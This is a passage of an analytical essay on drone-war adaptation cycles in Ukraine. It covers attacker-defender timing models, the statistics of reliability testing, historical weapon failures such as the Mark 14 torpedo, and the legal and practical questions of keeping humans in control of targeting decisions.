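Garfinkel and Dafoe model a single round of fighting. They suspected that adding more rounds would not change their basic results, but had not explored this in depth. Adaptation cycles consist of repeated rounds, so analysing them requires a different model.

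Suppose an attacker introduces a new version of a drone at regular intervals, and each countermeasure works against only one version. The share of time during which the newest version has no answer is then

**the smaller of 1 and (countermeasure time ÷ modification interval).**

The Ukrainian researchers who dismantle Gerans estimated that countering a modification takes four to six months, while new modifications appear every two to three. At the midpoints, 5 and 2.5 months, the defender is only halfway through countering one version when the next arrives, so at any moment two versions are flying that it can't yet counter.

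If the defender needs one month to counter a new version of the attacker's drone, and the attacker changes the drone every two months, the newest version is unanswered half the time. If engineers on both sides worked twice as fast, both periods would halve and the newest version would still be unanswered half the time.

| Case | Countermeasure time | Modification interval | Share of time unanswered |
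|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 month | 2 months | 50% |
| Both sides are twice as fast at everything | 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| Defender still needs half a month to deliver equipment | 0.75 | 1 | 75% |
| Attacker still needs a month to retool its factory | 0.5 | 1.5 | 33% |

In this model, the advantage depends on the ratio of the two sides' cycle times, so shorter cycles favour the attacker only when it can speed up more of its work than the defender can. Faster engineers do little for a defender whose delays come from delivering jammers to thousands of units, or for an attacker whose delays come from the factory.

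In the formula, the side making the changes can be the attacker or the defender. A defender can introduce new jammers or interceptors faster than the attacker can work around them. It is even possible that neither side can counter the other's newest weapon.

### Why interception rates rose anyway

The model suggests that Ukraine should have been unable to keep up with the Geran. But Ukraine's interception rate rose sharply in the spring of 2024, and again in the autumn of 2026 against jet-powered drones, so the model must be incomplete.

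The most important omission is that Ukraine's defences overlap, and some of them work against many versions of a drone. Suppose that guns and interceptors stop 70 of every 100 drones, whatever antenna the drones carry, and that jamming stops half of the remaining 30 if it works against that antenna. Ukraine would stop 85 drones when its jamming was up to date and 70 when it wasn't. If better guns and interceptors then stopped 90, Ukraine would stop at least 90 in total, even if its jamming was never up to date again.

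The antenna would still matter. In the first case, it doubles the number of drones that get through, from 15 to 30, which is a bigger difference for the people under attack than the change in the interception rate suggests.

The Hudson Institute reports that one Ukrainian interceptor, the Sting, has hit thousands of Shaheds, including some jet-powered ones, so a single design worked against several generations of the drone. But a fast enough drone can defeat even a general defence. *Ukraine's interceptor tech outpaced by Russia’s jet-powered Geran-5 drones* (Rushton, 2026) describes a Geran-5 strike on the headquarters of Ukraine's National Academy of Sciences that killed two people.

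A new version also takes time to become common. Russia needed about two and a half years to go from experimental jet drones to making 3,000 Geran-4s and Geran-5s a month, according to UNITED24 Media's *How Did Russia Go From Testing Jet Drones to Producing 3,000*. Suppose a new version's share of launches grows steadily from zero to 100% over 10 months, and the defender can counter it after five. By then the new version makes up half of launches, and its average share over those five months is a quarter. If the attacker could switch its whole fleet overnight, the defender couldn't counter any of the drones launched in those five months.

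Defenders can waste this time, as Ukraine partly did with the jets.

### A single strike, the front line and the whole war

The attacker has usually had the advantage in a single long-range strike. Kasapoğlu puts the price of a propeller-driven Shahed at $20,000 to $30,000, compared with about $450,000 for a missile from the German IRIS-T system and $3.7 million for the most expensive Patriot interceptor. Cheap interceptor drones narrow the gap, but Russia launched over 8,000 Shahed-type drones and decoys in May 2026, about twice as many as a year earlier.

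Russia has similar trouble defending itself. Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* (2026) reports that Ukrainian attacks on refineries and transport forced Russia to start overhauling its air defences. Andrei Belousov, the defence minister, promised a system covering the whole country by November.

Fast adaptation works against the attacker here too. Ukrainians told Ryan that a new way of getting past Russian air defences could stop working within a week or two. An attacker must keep changing its methods or soon lose its advantage, so some of its effort goes into maintaining its hit rate.

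At the front line, drones mostly help the side that stays put. An army has to move to take ground, and drones find and hit whatever moves. Ryan found that vehicles could barely operate within 15 kilometres of the front, so infantry walked 10 to 15 kilometres to their positions. Zagorodnyuk notes that earlier revolutions in military technology generally favoured the attacker, but this one seems to favour defence for now, or at least to stop either side from using the ground between them.

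The movement of the front supports him. Russian forces advanced an average of 13.2 square kilometres a day in 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War. That is roughly 4,800 square kilometres over the year, less than 1 percent of Ukraine, even though Ryan thought Russia was slightly ahead in adapting its tactics at the time.

The lead then changed hands, and by 2026 Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* described a significant shift in Ukraine's favour. The Council on Foreign Relations credits drones with much of Ukraine's success in retaking 78 square miles (about 200 square kilometres) in five days that February. In October, Russia took about 140 square kilometres and lost 167, according to the institute's figures, reported by Radio Free Europe's Ukrainian service. *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn* (Jomini of the West,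 2026) reported that Russia had its sixth net loss of territory in a row in the last week of November, but that Ukraine gained nothing new.

Whichever side was ahead in drones gained some ground but did not break through. Short cycles may not be the only reason, because minefields and exhausted armies also slow an advance. NV's *Russian forces lose initiative across most front sectors amid record October losses* points to casualties as another reason Russia was struggling.

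Russia has done worse over the whole war than its success in single strikes would suggest. After almost five years, it has not conquered Ukraine, and Ukraine has not driven it out. Ryan called Ukraine's long-range strikes extremely important but not enough to bring Putin to negotiate. Russia's strikes haven't made Ukraine give up either, although *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 3, 2026* (Bern, 2026) described Russia intensifying them, with three daytime attacks in a row on Kyiv.

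An attack in a single battle can also be part of a defence in the wider war. Ukrainian drone boats attack warships to keep Ukrainian ports open, and FPV pilots destroy advancing vehicles to hold a trench. Counting hits would therefore overstate how much the technology helps someone trying to conquer a country.

The war in Ukraine alone isn't enough to prove that short cycles make conquest hard. Western aid, Russia's early mistakes and Ukraine's determination also matter, and we can't observe how the same war would have gone with longer cycles.

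### Radio beams in 1940 and an acoustic torpedo in 1943

Militaries went through fast adaptation cycles long before drones. In 1940, German bombers found British targets at night by following a radio beam and dropping their bombs where a second beam crossed it. The British scientist R. V. Jones figured out how this system, Knickebein, worked. An aircraft confirmed that the beams existed in June, and British jammers were making them unreliable by the autumn.

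Germany already had a more accurate system, X-Gerät, which used higher frequencies. On 14 November, a specialist unit used it to find Coventry and set fires that guided more than 400 other bombers. Britain had built jammers for X-Gerät by then, but they transmitted the wrong tone, which the German receivers filtered out, as Jones recounts in his memoir, *Most Secret War* (1978).

The raid on Coventry shows that a new device can matter before most of the force has it, if the few aircraft that carry it can guide the others.

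The third system, Y-Gerät, also measured the bomber's distance from a ground station. Jones's team worked out the principle before Germany relied on it heavily, and British transmitters began disrupting it almost immediately in early 1941. The time Britain needed to respond had fallen from months to almost nothing because it had used prisoners' conversations, intercepted messages and wrecked aircraft to prepare the countermeasure in advance.

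The attacker was winning the contest in the autumn of 1940, and the defender was winning it by the following spring. Neither advantage decided the campaign. London was so large that bombers could find it without beams. The bombing killed more than 40,000 British civilians before Germany moved most of its bombers east in May 1941 to attack the Soviet Union, but Britain stayed in the war.

In September 1943, German submarines returned to the North Atlantic with a torpedo that steered towards the sound of a ship's propellers. They used it mainly against the warships protecting convoys, and it sank three of them in its first big battle. Within weeks, Allied warships were towing noisemakers that drew the torpedoes away. The Allies understood the principle because they had intelligence about the weapon and already had a homing torpedo of their own.

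The noisemakers had the drawback of making it harder for a ship to hear submarines. But the German fleet never received useful numbers of torpedoes that could reliably resist them. If the countermeasure time was three weeks and the next version was more than a year away, the model gives an unanswered share of less than 6 percent.

The Germans didn't realise how little they had gained. Submarine crews dived deep after firing and judged their success by the sound of explosions, and the German navy believed the new torpedo had sunk about a dozen escorts in that first battle. A side that can't see its results may keep relying on an advantage it has already lost.

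### Attacking and moving first

Germany was both the attacker and the side that introduced the new weapon in these two contests, so they can't show whether attacking or innovating gave it the early advantage. In the war in Ukraine, the defender sometimes moved first. Russia defended against Excalibur shells by jamming them, and Ukraine defended against drones with interceptors, which Russia later answered with jet-powered drones. In these cases, the side that had made the latest effective change had the advantage.

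Even that advantage is uncertain. Being the first to use fibre-optic drones in quantity mattered more than being the first to build one. A side can also reveal an idea by trying it too early. CSIS describes Russia testing changes to its Geran drones in combat before standardising the ones that work, which gives Ukraine wreckage to study.

Jervis meant a different kind of first move, striking first in a war, and he treated its advantage as part of the offence-defence balance, alongside how effectively each side can use its money. Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann later argued for keeping the first-strike advantage separate from the balance, and Garfinkel and Dafoe agree. A country could find conquest very difficult and still gain a lot from destroying its enemy's aircraft on the first morning of a war.

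Short cycles might make striking first more tempting. A government that expects its rival to counter a new weapon within three months could decide to attack before it loses its chance. But in peacetime the rival may not have encountered the weapon yet, so the three months may not have started. A government has less reason to hurry if it can keep its weapon secret, and more if it suspects that spies have stolen the design.

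## Do short cycles reduce testing and safety margins?

A government that hurries to use a weapon before its rival can counter it has less time to find out how the weapon fails. How much this matters depends on how reliable the weapon has to be, and a team can use basic statistics to work out how much reliability it can prove between versions.

### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a drone fails in a fraction *p* of its flights, and the failures are independent. The chance of *n* flights in a row without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After such a run, a team can rule out any *p* that would have made the run less than 5 percent likely, which leaves values below roughly 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gives an upper limit on the failure rate with 95 percent confidence.

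| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed | Time at 20 trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 30 | 1.5 days |
| 1% or more | 300 | 15 days |
| 0.1% or more | 3,000 | 150 days |
| 0.01% or more | 30,000 | Over 4 years |

The Ukrainian researchers who dismantle Gerans estimated that Russia can modify them every two to three months. A team running 20 trials a day could complete 1,200 to 1,800 trials in that time and show a failure rate below about 0.2 percent, but only if it kept testing until the next version arrived. If it stopped halfway so that soldiers could use the weapon, it could show a rate below 0.3 to 0.5 percent. A front-line workshop that changes its drones every two weeks has time for 280 trials at the same pace and can't quite show a rate below 1 percent.

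These figures assume no failures during testing. One failure raises the number of trials needed to rule out a 1 percent failure rate from 300 to about 470. Even a drone with a true failure rate of 0.5 percent has only about a 22 percent chance of completing 300 flights without a failure.

A short cycle therefore limits how much reliability anyone can demonstrate, whatever the weapon's true reliability. This hardly matters for ordinary faults. An FPV crew can tolerate a drone that misses one time in three, and a few dozen flights will show whether a new radio works most of the time. The limit matters for faults that kill the wrong people. If a drone attacked a friendly vehicle once in 500 flights, an army that flew 5,000 of them a day would hit its own side ten times daily. Ruling out that rate takes 1,500 trials, or 75 days at 20 trials a day, and by then the next version may already be at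 the front.

### When a change restarts the count

Strictly speaking, every software change reduces testing and safety margins. A bridge that holds ten tonnes will also hold nine, but software can fail on one odd combination of inputs and work on all the similar ones. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it can make the program. In their view, the only way to become confident in a repair is to run the program for a long time without a failure that the repair caused.

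Engineers often find this too strict and instead count the old version's whole record in the new one's favour. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) proposes a method for giving self-driving cars partial credit for earlier trials. In its example, a car has driven in a city through autumn and winter and now faces spring and summer. If assessors are 90 percent confident that the new season is no more dangerous than the old one, 1,000 failure-free winter trials replace about 120 summer trials. A drone team that applied the same discount to 1,000 failure-free trials and ran 20 trials a day would save about six days of testing.

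Wartime engineers can probably justify a smaller reduction in testing, because a drone's software changes while an enemy works to make its surroundings harder to handle. The car's software stayed the same and its surroundings became easier.

Doubt about a new version can also swamp a good record. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, give a formula for the worst failure rate that assessors should expect before they have tested the new version:

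**1 − (1 − old failure rate) × confidence that the new version is no worse.**

If the old version fails once in 1,000 uses and the engineers are 90 percent sure that the new one is no worse, the worst-case chance that the new one fails on a given use is about 10 percent. Almost all of that comes from the 10 percent of doubt, because the engineers have to allow for a new version that always fails. A few dozen trials would rule out anything that bad, but proving a very low failure rate still takes far more testing. In one case in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), the old version of a self-driving car had driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessors were 80 percent confident that the new version was safer. The new version still needed to drive 69 million miles of its own to support a claim of being 100 times safer than human drivers.

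Test results can also become outdated when the weapon itself hasn't changed. Once Russia began jamming Excalibur shells, earlier American tests were of little use for predicting how the shells would perform in Ukraine. An army that slowed its own changes to allow more testing would still find some of its results less useful whenever the enemy fielded a new jammer or decoy.

### Armies that harmed themselves

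The political scientist Kendrick Kuo studies military innovations that left the forces adopting them weaker. Kuo (2022) argues in his dissertation that the capabilities a force loses through innovation may matter as much as those it gains. He expects innovation to do the most harm when a force's commitments grow while its budget shrinks, because its leaders then bet on a new capability before they have good evidence for it and fund it by cutting back methods that already work.

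His main example is British tanks. According to War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, the British army between the world wars set up an experimental mechanised force, ran inventive exercises and wrote a forward-looking doctrine. The doctrine relied too heavily on tanks and too little on combining them with infantry and artillery, and British forces suffered for it in North Africa in 1941 and 1942. Germany also innovated with tanks but kept the older practice of making the different arms fight together.

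Kuo limits his theory to peacetime innovation because armies in combat can see what is failing. His theory therefore applies better to the United States, which is buying drones in bulk and has cut its independent testing office, than to Ukraine. Ukrainian brigades can still fall back on their infantry and radio-controlled drones if a new type performs poorly.

The Mark 14, the main torpedo of American submarines when the United States entered the Second World War, is a classic case of a weapon that went to war barely tested. It had a secret magnetic device that was supposed to set it off beneath a ship's hull, where an explosion does the most damage. *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study* (Matthews, 2011) reports that the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance fired only two live torpedoes before starting production, and that one of them failed. Each torpedo cost about $10,000, and the bureau had little money.

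The bureau ran other tests, but they could not have found the main faults. According to *H-008-3* (Cox, 2017), part of the Navy's own history, testers replaced the magnetic sensor with an upward-looking camera and counted a torpedo that passed under the target as a success. A torpedo that ran too deep would pass that test.

The real torpedo ran about 10 feet too deep. Its magnetic trigger often went off early, partly because the Earth's magnetic field varies by location. Its backup contact trigger tended to jam when the torpedo struck a ship squarely, so a perfect shot was more likely to fail than a glancing one. Because each fault hid the next, crews had little reason to suspect the contact trigger while their torpedoes were passing under ships. When the Navy switched off the magnetic trigger in June 1943, the number of duds went up.

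The US Navy took 21 months of war to find and fix all three faults in the Mark 14 torpedo. The Bureau of Ordnance at first blamed the crews, and the Navy relieved some captains of command for supposed incompetence. By early 1944 the torpedo was very reliable, apart from a tendency to run in circles that engineers never completely fixed.

Work on the torpedo began in 1922, so the bureau had almost 20 years to test it. Secrecy, a lack of money and a monopoly on torpedo-making explain its failure better than any race does. Japan developed its own advanced torpedo between the early 1920s and 1935. It tested the weapon extensively against real ships and had several accidental explosions, but ended up with a dependable torpedo. The two cases are strong evidence that realistic testing matters, but they can't show that short cycles make militaries skip it.

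### The case for testing in combat

The Mark 14 also supports the view that speed makes weapons safer. Its faults lasted so long because submarine crews' complaints took months to change anything in Washington. Ukrainian crews, who often help modify their own drones, would probably have fixed or dropped such a weapon within weeks.

Combat also provides more trials than any test range can. Ukrainian companies built 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025, or more than 12,000 a day. If 1 percent of those carried a new version of some software, that version would complete 3,000 flights in about 25 days. A team running 20 trials a day would need 150 days. Every combat flight would also face real jamming, real weather and a tired crew, which test ranges don't reproduce well.

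Supporters of speed add that a safe but outdated weapon can get its users killed. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that military systems often have looser safety requirements than similar civilian ones. The sophisticated technology needed to protect against the enemy conflicts with the simple, conservative designs needed to protect against a system's own faults. In his study for SCSP, Ryan urges American leaders to take more risk with new technology and tolerate more failure, but he also wants the service chiefs to define which failures are acceptable.

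Testing can be weighed against delay by estimating the expected harm from skipping a test:

**chance of a fault × harm per day while the fault lasts × days until someone finds and fixes it.**

Suppose a new interceptor would save one life a day, so delaying it for a 15-day test would lead to 15 deaths and a 150-day test to 150. Suppose also that there is a 20 percent chance of a fault that would kill one person a day, and that either test would find it. If crews would notice the fault within five days anyway, skipping the test would lead to one death on average, and the army should send the interceptor straight to the front. If nobody would notice for six months, skipping the test would lead to 36 deaths on average, so the 15-day test would be worth doing but the 150-day test would not.

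These numbers are invented to illustrate the disagreement. Both sides can accept that delay kills people, but they differ over how long a dangerous fault would go unfixed once a system is in use, which depends mostly on the kind of fault.

### Faults that use doesn't find

| Failure | Who sees it | What tends to happen |
|---|---|---|
| The drone won't start or crashes at launch | The crew, at once | The crew complains or stops ordering it |
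| The drone flies but keeps missing | The crew, if the video lasts | The crew may blame jamming, weather or the pilot |
| The drone or its jammer harms friendly forces | The unit it harms | That unit may not know the cause |
| The drone hits civilians behind enemy lines | Mostly the other side | The developers may never hear of it |

Combat readily exposes the faults at the top of the table, such as the defective 3D-printed parts that Ukrainian crews complained about or a radio on a frequency that the enemy can already jam.

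The Mark 14 torpedo belongs in the second row. By June 1942, American submarines had fired more than 800 of them with little success. Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood then had crews fire a short series into fishing nets off the Australian coast, and the holes showed how deep the torpedoes were running. Shots at ships hadn't revealed this because a captain watching through a periscope couldn't tell a bad torpedo from bad aim.

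Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, examined car logs that record that the software made an error but not which kind, such as whether the warning system braked for no reason or failed to brake for a pedestrian. They found that such logs can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use them cautiously. Drone crews have the advantage of video, but if they record only "missed", their records have the same weakness. Four errors in 50,000 decisions by targeting software could mean that the drone ignored four tanks or attacked four buses.

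Rare faults are hard to find even with good records. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control program whose engineers fixed each fault as it appeared in testing. Improving its reliability by a factor of less than four took almost 12 times as much running time, because the common faults showed up early and the rest appeared rarely. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

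An army flying thousands of drones a day can discover rare failures quickly, provided that someone reports them. If drones attack a civilian vehicle once in 1,000 flights on average, there is a 95 percent chance of at least one such attack in 3,000 flights. If developers hear about only one in ten of these attacks, they need about 30,000 flights for the same chance of hearing about one.

The missing reports are unlikely to be a random sample. Ukrainian investigators, not Russian ones, worked out what had gone wrong in the petrol station strike in Zaporizhzhia. Russian developers could have learned about the crash from news reports, but the Russian army had aimed the drone at a civilian site and may not have counted the deaths as a failure, in which case more flights would not lead to a correction.

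Fast updates may also make software worse in conditions that nobody is testing. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) warns that repeated tuning for one setting can reduce a model's performance in others, including settings that its training covered. For example, a system trained on many kinds of terrain but validated only in temperate Europe may do badly in the tropics. If engineers retrain a drone every night on pictures from the front, they could see its results there improve each week without noticing that it is getting worse at recognising an ambulance in a city.

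Short cycles therefore seem to do little harm to safety where the user suffers from the fault and can see it, and may even help. They do more harm where the victims are civilians or another unit, because the army gets neither long testing nor quick correction. This conclusion is based on how faults come to light, since it can't be tested against public casualty figures. Schwennesen and colleagues give no count of civilians or friendly soldiers harmed by faulty systems.

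### Checks that fit between versions

Testing only the parts that changed takes the least effort. This works when engineers keep the parts separate, so that a new radio can't affect the program that recognises targets. They can then spend their 300 trials on the radio and rely on most of their earlier evidence about the rest. It works badly for a retrained recognition model, because retraining can change its response to any picture.

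Engineers can test a retrained model on stored pictures instead of in flight trials. In the earlier example, a program wrongly marks one civilian vehicle in 100, so about half of its targets in a city are civilian. To cut that share to 1 percent, it could wrongly mark only about one in 10,000. To show that it meets this limit, engineers would have to test it on around 31,000 civilian vehicles without a mistake. That is far more than flight trials could supply, but a computer can process that many pictures overnight.

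The test pictures have to resemble the place where the drone will fly, and Ukraine's training dataset lists labels only for military targets. Engineers must also keep some pictures out of development, or they will tune the model to the test. Testing on pictures reveals only recognition errors, so it would not have stopped the Zaporizhzhia drone from hitting a building.

Limits on use can achieve the same safety with much less evidence. An army could restrict the same program to roads where almost all the traffic is military, and it would then need no further trials for the city. It could also set a time after which the drone must stop searching. Beskrestnov described a drone over Kyiv with no such limit, which keeps looking for a target until it runs out of fuel. Limits make the army miss some targets, and they work only as well as the drone's navigation, which the enemy is trying to jam.

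Staged release, giving a new version to a few users before everyone else, is standard in aviation. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) explains the reasoning. An airliner may make only about 1,000 test flights before certification, while the whole fleet may make hundreds of millions of flights over its lifetime. Since regulators can't ask for proof covering all of those flights, they need enough confidence for the first six months with a small fleet. The flights in those months then supply the evidence for a larger fleet. Salako and Muhammad describe similar proposals for self-driving cars.

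An army can use the rule of three to judge how fast to expand use. After *n* uses without a harmful failure, another *m* uses could plausibly bring up to 3*m*/*n* harmful failures. Going straight from 100 uses to 3,200 would risk up to about 93. Doubling the total at each step would risk up to about three per step, and the army could stop expanding if any occurred. Doubling would take five steps, or five weeks if collecting and checking the results took a week each time.

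A five-week review fits within an interval of two to three months, but there seems to be no published evidence that an army has completed one in war. Ukraine's April 2026 rules for limited trials in combat come closest. Schwennesen and colleagues found such reviews underdeveloped compared with the pace of change. They recommend placing legal and technical reviewers close to the units, so that checks continue once a weapon is in use, and testing whether operators can stop it rather than assuming they can.

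Staged releases carry a risk in war that airlines don't face, because each early use gives the enemy a chance to recover the new version and start on a countermeasure. A five-week release could use up a new radio frequency's whole advantage, since Watling put the time for countermeasures to emerge at two weeks. But radios have little need for staged releases, because crews notice almost at once when one stops working. Targeting software needs them much more, because its developers may never learn of its worst mistakes.

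## Do short cycles take people out of decisions to attack?

Mistakes in targeting software do the most harm when nobody checks the target before the drone attacks. Many people who follow the war in Ukraine expect armies to stop checking. They argue that jamming cuts the link to the operator, so the operator can't decide, that attacks are becoming too fast for a person to judge, and that trained operators are scarce while drones are plentiful. They conclude that an army that keeps people involved will lose to one that doesn't.

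| Claim | Timescale | Ways to keep a person choosing the target |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming cuts the link | Adaptation cycle | New frequencies, relays, cable, terminal guidance |
| Attacks are too fast for people | Engagement tempo | Earlier warning, or approval in advance for a set area and time |
| Operators are scarce | Months of training, which frequent new equipment makes harder | Software that flies the drone once a person has picked the target |

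The conclusion about losing holds only if taking people out brings an advantage that the army can't get in one of these other ways.

### When the link fails

The claim about jamming has the most evidence, since both armies have lost huge numbers of drones to jamming. But most of their countermeasures left the operator in control. Pilots steer fibre-optic drones all the way to the target, Russian operators can now redirect Gerans by mesh radio, and terminal guidance takes over only after a person has picked the target.

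A drone that loses its link doesn't have to choose its own target. Its developers decide beforehand whether it will abandon the attack, continue to a target or place that a person chose, or search for something to hit. Jamming forces developers to plan for a lost link, but it doesn't force them to choose the search. If some drones over Kyiv do keep searching, as Beskrestnov described, their developers programmed them to do so.

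Letting drones search for their own targets after they lose their link can add some hits. Suppose an army sends 100 FPV drones with terminal guidance, and jammers cut the link to 30 of them before the pilot has found a target. If 80 percent of the other 70 hit, the army gets 56 hits. If the 30 lost drones search for targets and 40 percent succeed, the total rises to 68. But if a better link cut early losses to 10 drones, the army would get 72 hits at the same 80 percent hit rate, with a person choosing every target.

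These numbers are invented, and the pilots would do worse if no better link were available. This is most likely to happen far behind the front, where cables don't reach and relays are few, and against moving vehicles. A person can choose a refinery or a substation before launch because it doesn't move.

### Too little time to decide

Navies have let warship software fire at incoming missiles for decades. A missile flying at 300 metres a second that appears 25 kilometres away leaves the crew a little over 80 seconds to respond.

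Adaptation can also leave defenders less time to engage a target, as Russia's move to jet-powered Geran drones did. But handing a decision to software does the least harm in air defence, because a Geran has nobody on board and a commander can declare in advance that anything flying at a certain speed, in a certain area and at a certain hour is hostile. The main danger is to friendly aircraft.

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as a missile aimed at the radar, and the soldiers had about a minute to decide. A British inquiry found that the computer's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad for the threat Iraq posed. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed too. People made the decision to fire, but much of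 the mistake came from settings that somebody should have checked before the battery went to Iraq.

Attacks on ground targets are seldom so rushed. An FPV pilot usually flies for several minutes before reaching a target, and a dugout or a parked truck will still be there when the drone arrives. A soldier running between two trees will be gone, but armies have always accepted such misses.

### Too few pilots

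Russia lacked the skilled people to expand its Rubicon drone units, according to the Institute for the Study of War, so at least one side has had a shortage. But the scarce skill is flying, and if Bondar's estimates are right, terminal guidance lets the same pilot score about five times as many hits while still picking every target.

Software could go further and fly the drones the whole way, leaving people only to approve attacks. A person who spent 30 seconds on each decision could handle 120 an hour, far more than anyone could fly. A shortage of people is therefore a weak reason by itself to drop human approval. It is a stronger reason when combined with jamming, which can cut off the picture that the person approving needs from the drone. The shortage also makes approval worse where the army keeps it, because someone on their hundredth decision of the hour is unlikely to look very hard.

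### Does the army that keeps people involved lose?

The argument assumes a standard trap from game theory. Dasdan (2026) gives its two central conditions in *The Tragedy of Productivity*: each side does better by not holding back, whatever the other side does, and both end up worse off than if both had held back. He illustrates the pressure with the drone war, in which both countries rapidly increased their production and use of drones despite international talks about weapons.

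More drones don't necessarily mean fewer people in the decisions, though. The trap applies to autonomous weapons only if searching drones beat piloted ones even against an enemy that keeps its pilots. In the example above, that depends entirely on whether the army could have had a better link. The fighting in 2026 also doesn't show that the trap applies. By Beskrestnov's account, Russia was ahead in autonomous drones, yet it lost more ground than it took in October. Neither side used such drones in large numbers, so this is a poor test, but an army that kept its operators evidently did not collapse.

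Dasdan also points out that Jervis described a second kind of arms competition, in which a state prefers restraint as long as it expects others to show it. If that is the situation, each government's beliefs about the other matter more than the hit rates. Russia's tests in Zaporizhzhia could then lead Ukraine to drop its own limits even if the drones performed poorly.

### Approving an attack and reviewing a weapon

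People decide how an army uses force at two separate stages. First, engineers, lawyers and officials review a weapon, or an update to it, and decide whether anyone should use it. Later, an operator or commander approves a particular attack.

A two-month adaptation cycle can use up all the time the reviewers have, even though the operator still has the same 30 seconds. Suppose Blue, from the hypothetical jamming example, strictly requires a person to approve every attack, but also retrains its recognition software every night. On Monday, 19 of every 20 vehicles the software labels as army trucks are army trucks. After Tuesday's update, only 15 of every 20 are, and nobody tells the pilots. They follow the rule as carefully as before but with worse information, and those who can't make out the vehicle on a poor video link will attack more civilians.

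Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, goes further. In UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, he calls keeping a human in the loop "a nonsensical argument" because operators are almost always under pressure to defer to the software's speed and authority. That describes the Patriot crew well, but it is too sweeping for an FPV pilot who has a clear picture and several minutes to study it, and can see that a supposed truck is actually a bus.

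### What Article 36 requires

International law is more explicit about reviewing weapons than about approving attacks with them. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties, when they study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Russia and Ukraine are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but it reviews weapons under its own rules, including Directive 3000.09.

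The article doesn't set out a method or make states publish their results, so outsiders can rarely tell whether a review took place. It also doesn't cover updates. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation and guardian of the Geneva Conventions, advised in its 2006 guide that a state should review a weapon again if a modification alters how it works. *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN group of governmental experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), similarly proposed that states "should" review changes that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, replied that weapon reviews are already a legal obligation and that the other measures listed in the draft should become law too.

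One legal review of a new artillery shell may last for decades. But a lawyer reviewing recognition software has to know how well it tells soldiers from civilians, and that can change when the software is retrained overnight.

Legal reviews could take a lot of work. If one lawyer needed two weeks to review each of the 413 drone systems that Ukraine approved in the first half of 2026, the ministry would need about 32 lawyers working full time. If engineers also changed each system twice, and each change required another two-week review, it would need about 95. Most of these drones probably carry ordinary explosives and have a pilot, so a lawyer might clear one in an afternoon. The hard cases are drones with software that helps choose targets, and engineers have to keep changing that software as the enemy finds new ways to fool it.

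Meanwhile, the procedures around legal review are getting shorter. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence has announced changes to three government resolutions to get new products to units sooner (*Ministry of Defence streamlines weapons codification*). Faster paperwork needn't weaken a legal review, but Schwennesen and colleagues found that the reviews were already lagging behind the units.

Limits on use, which reduce the testing a drone needs, would also help lawyers keep up. Lawyers could approve a drone for attacks on tanks and artillery only, whatever software it runs that week. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a similar rule, which would confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. The ICRC contrasts these with a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a day and then returns to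 its normal route. A program that learned to attack the bus that day would be wrong to attack it the next, even if its code hadn't changed.

It is also getting harder to say what counts as the weapon. The legal scholar Aurel Sari argues in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that the UN group's newest definition may cover any part of a network that could contribute to an autonomous attack. Read literally, the definition might require a legal review of software such as Ukraine's Avengers, which only marks vehicles on video, if an autonomous drone could also use its output. Sari doubts that the drafters' intentions on this are clear.

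### Ukrainian and Russian policy

Ukraine's Defence Ministry bars fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify targets in the final stage of an interception, according to an August 2026 article in UNITED24 Media. But the article also reports that Ukraine has no official policy on deploying autonomous weapons, so the ministry's rule seems to be an operating instruction, which it could change without a public debate.

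Ukrainians have also attacked without an operator, either in breach of the rule or before it existed. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone engineer, told New Scientist that ten quadcopters attacked Russian positions near Bakhmut about two years ago with no connection to an operator. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. Operators flew other drones in afterwards and found that the attack had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. UNITED24 Media calls his statements the only evidence so far that such drones have killed soldiers, and he works in the industry.

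Ukrainian officials have supported both autonomous weapons and rules on AI in weapons. Fedorov, then the digital minister, told the Associated Press in January 2023 that fully autonomous drones were a "logical and inevitable next step", and by July 2026 he was describing Ukrainian tests of them in Crimea. Zelenskyy asked the UN General Assembly in September 2025 for global rules on AI in weapons. These positions are compatible if Ukraine wants limits that also bind Russia but doesn't intend to wait for them. Geneva Call's *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2025), a booklet on the laws of war that draws on Ukrainian military doctrine, already defines an autonomous system as one that can select and engage targets unaided within preset limits.

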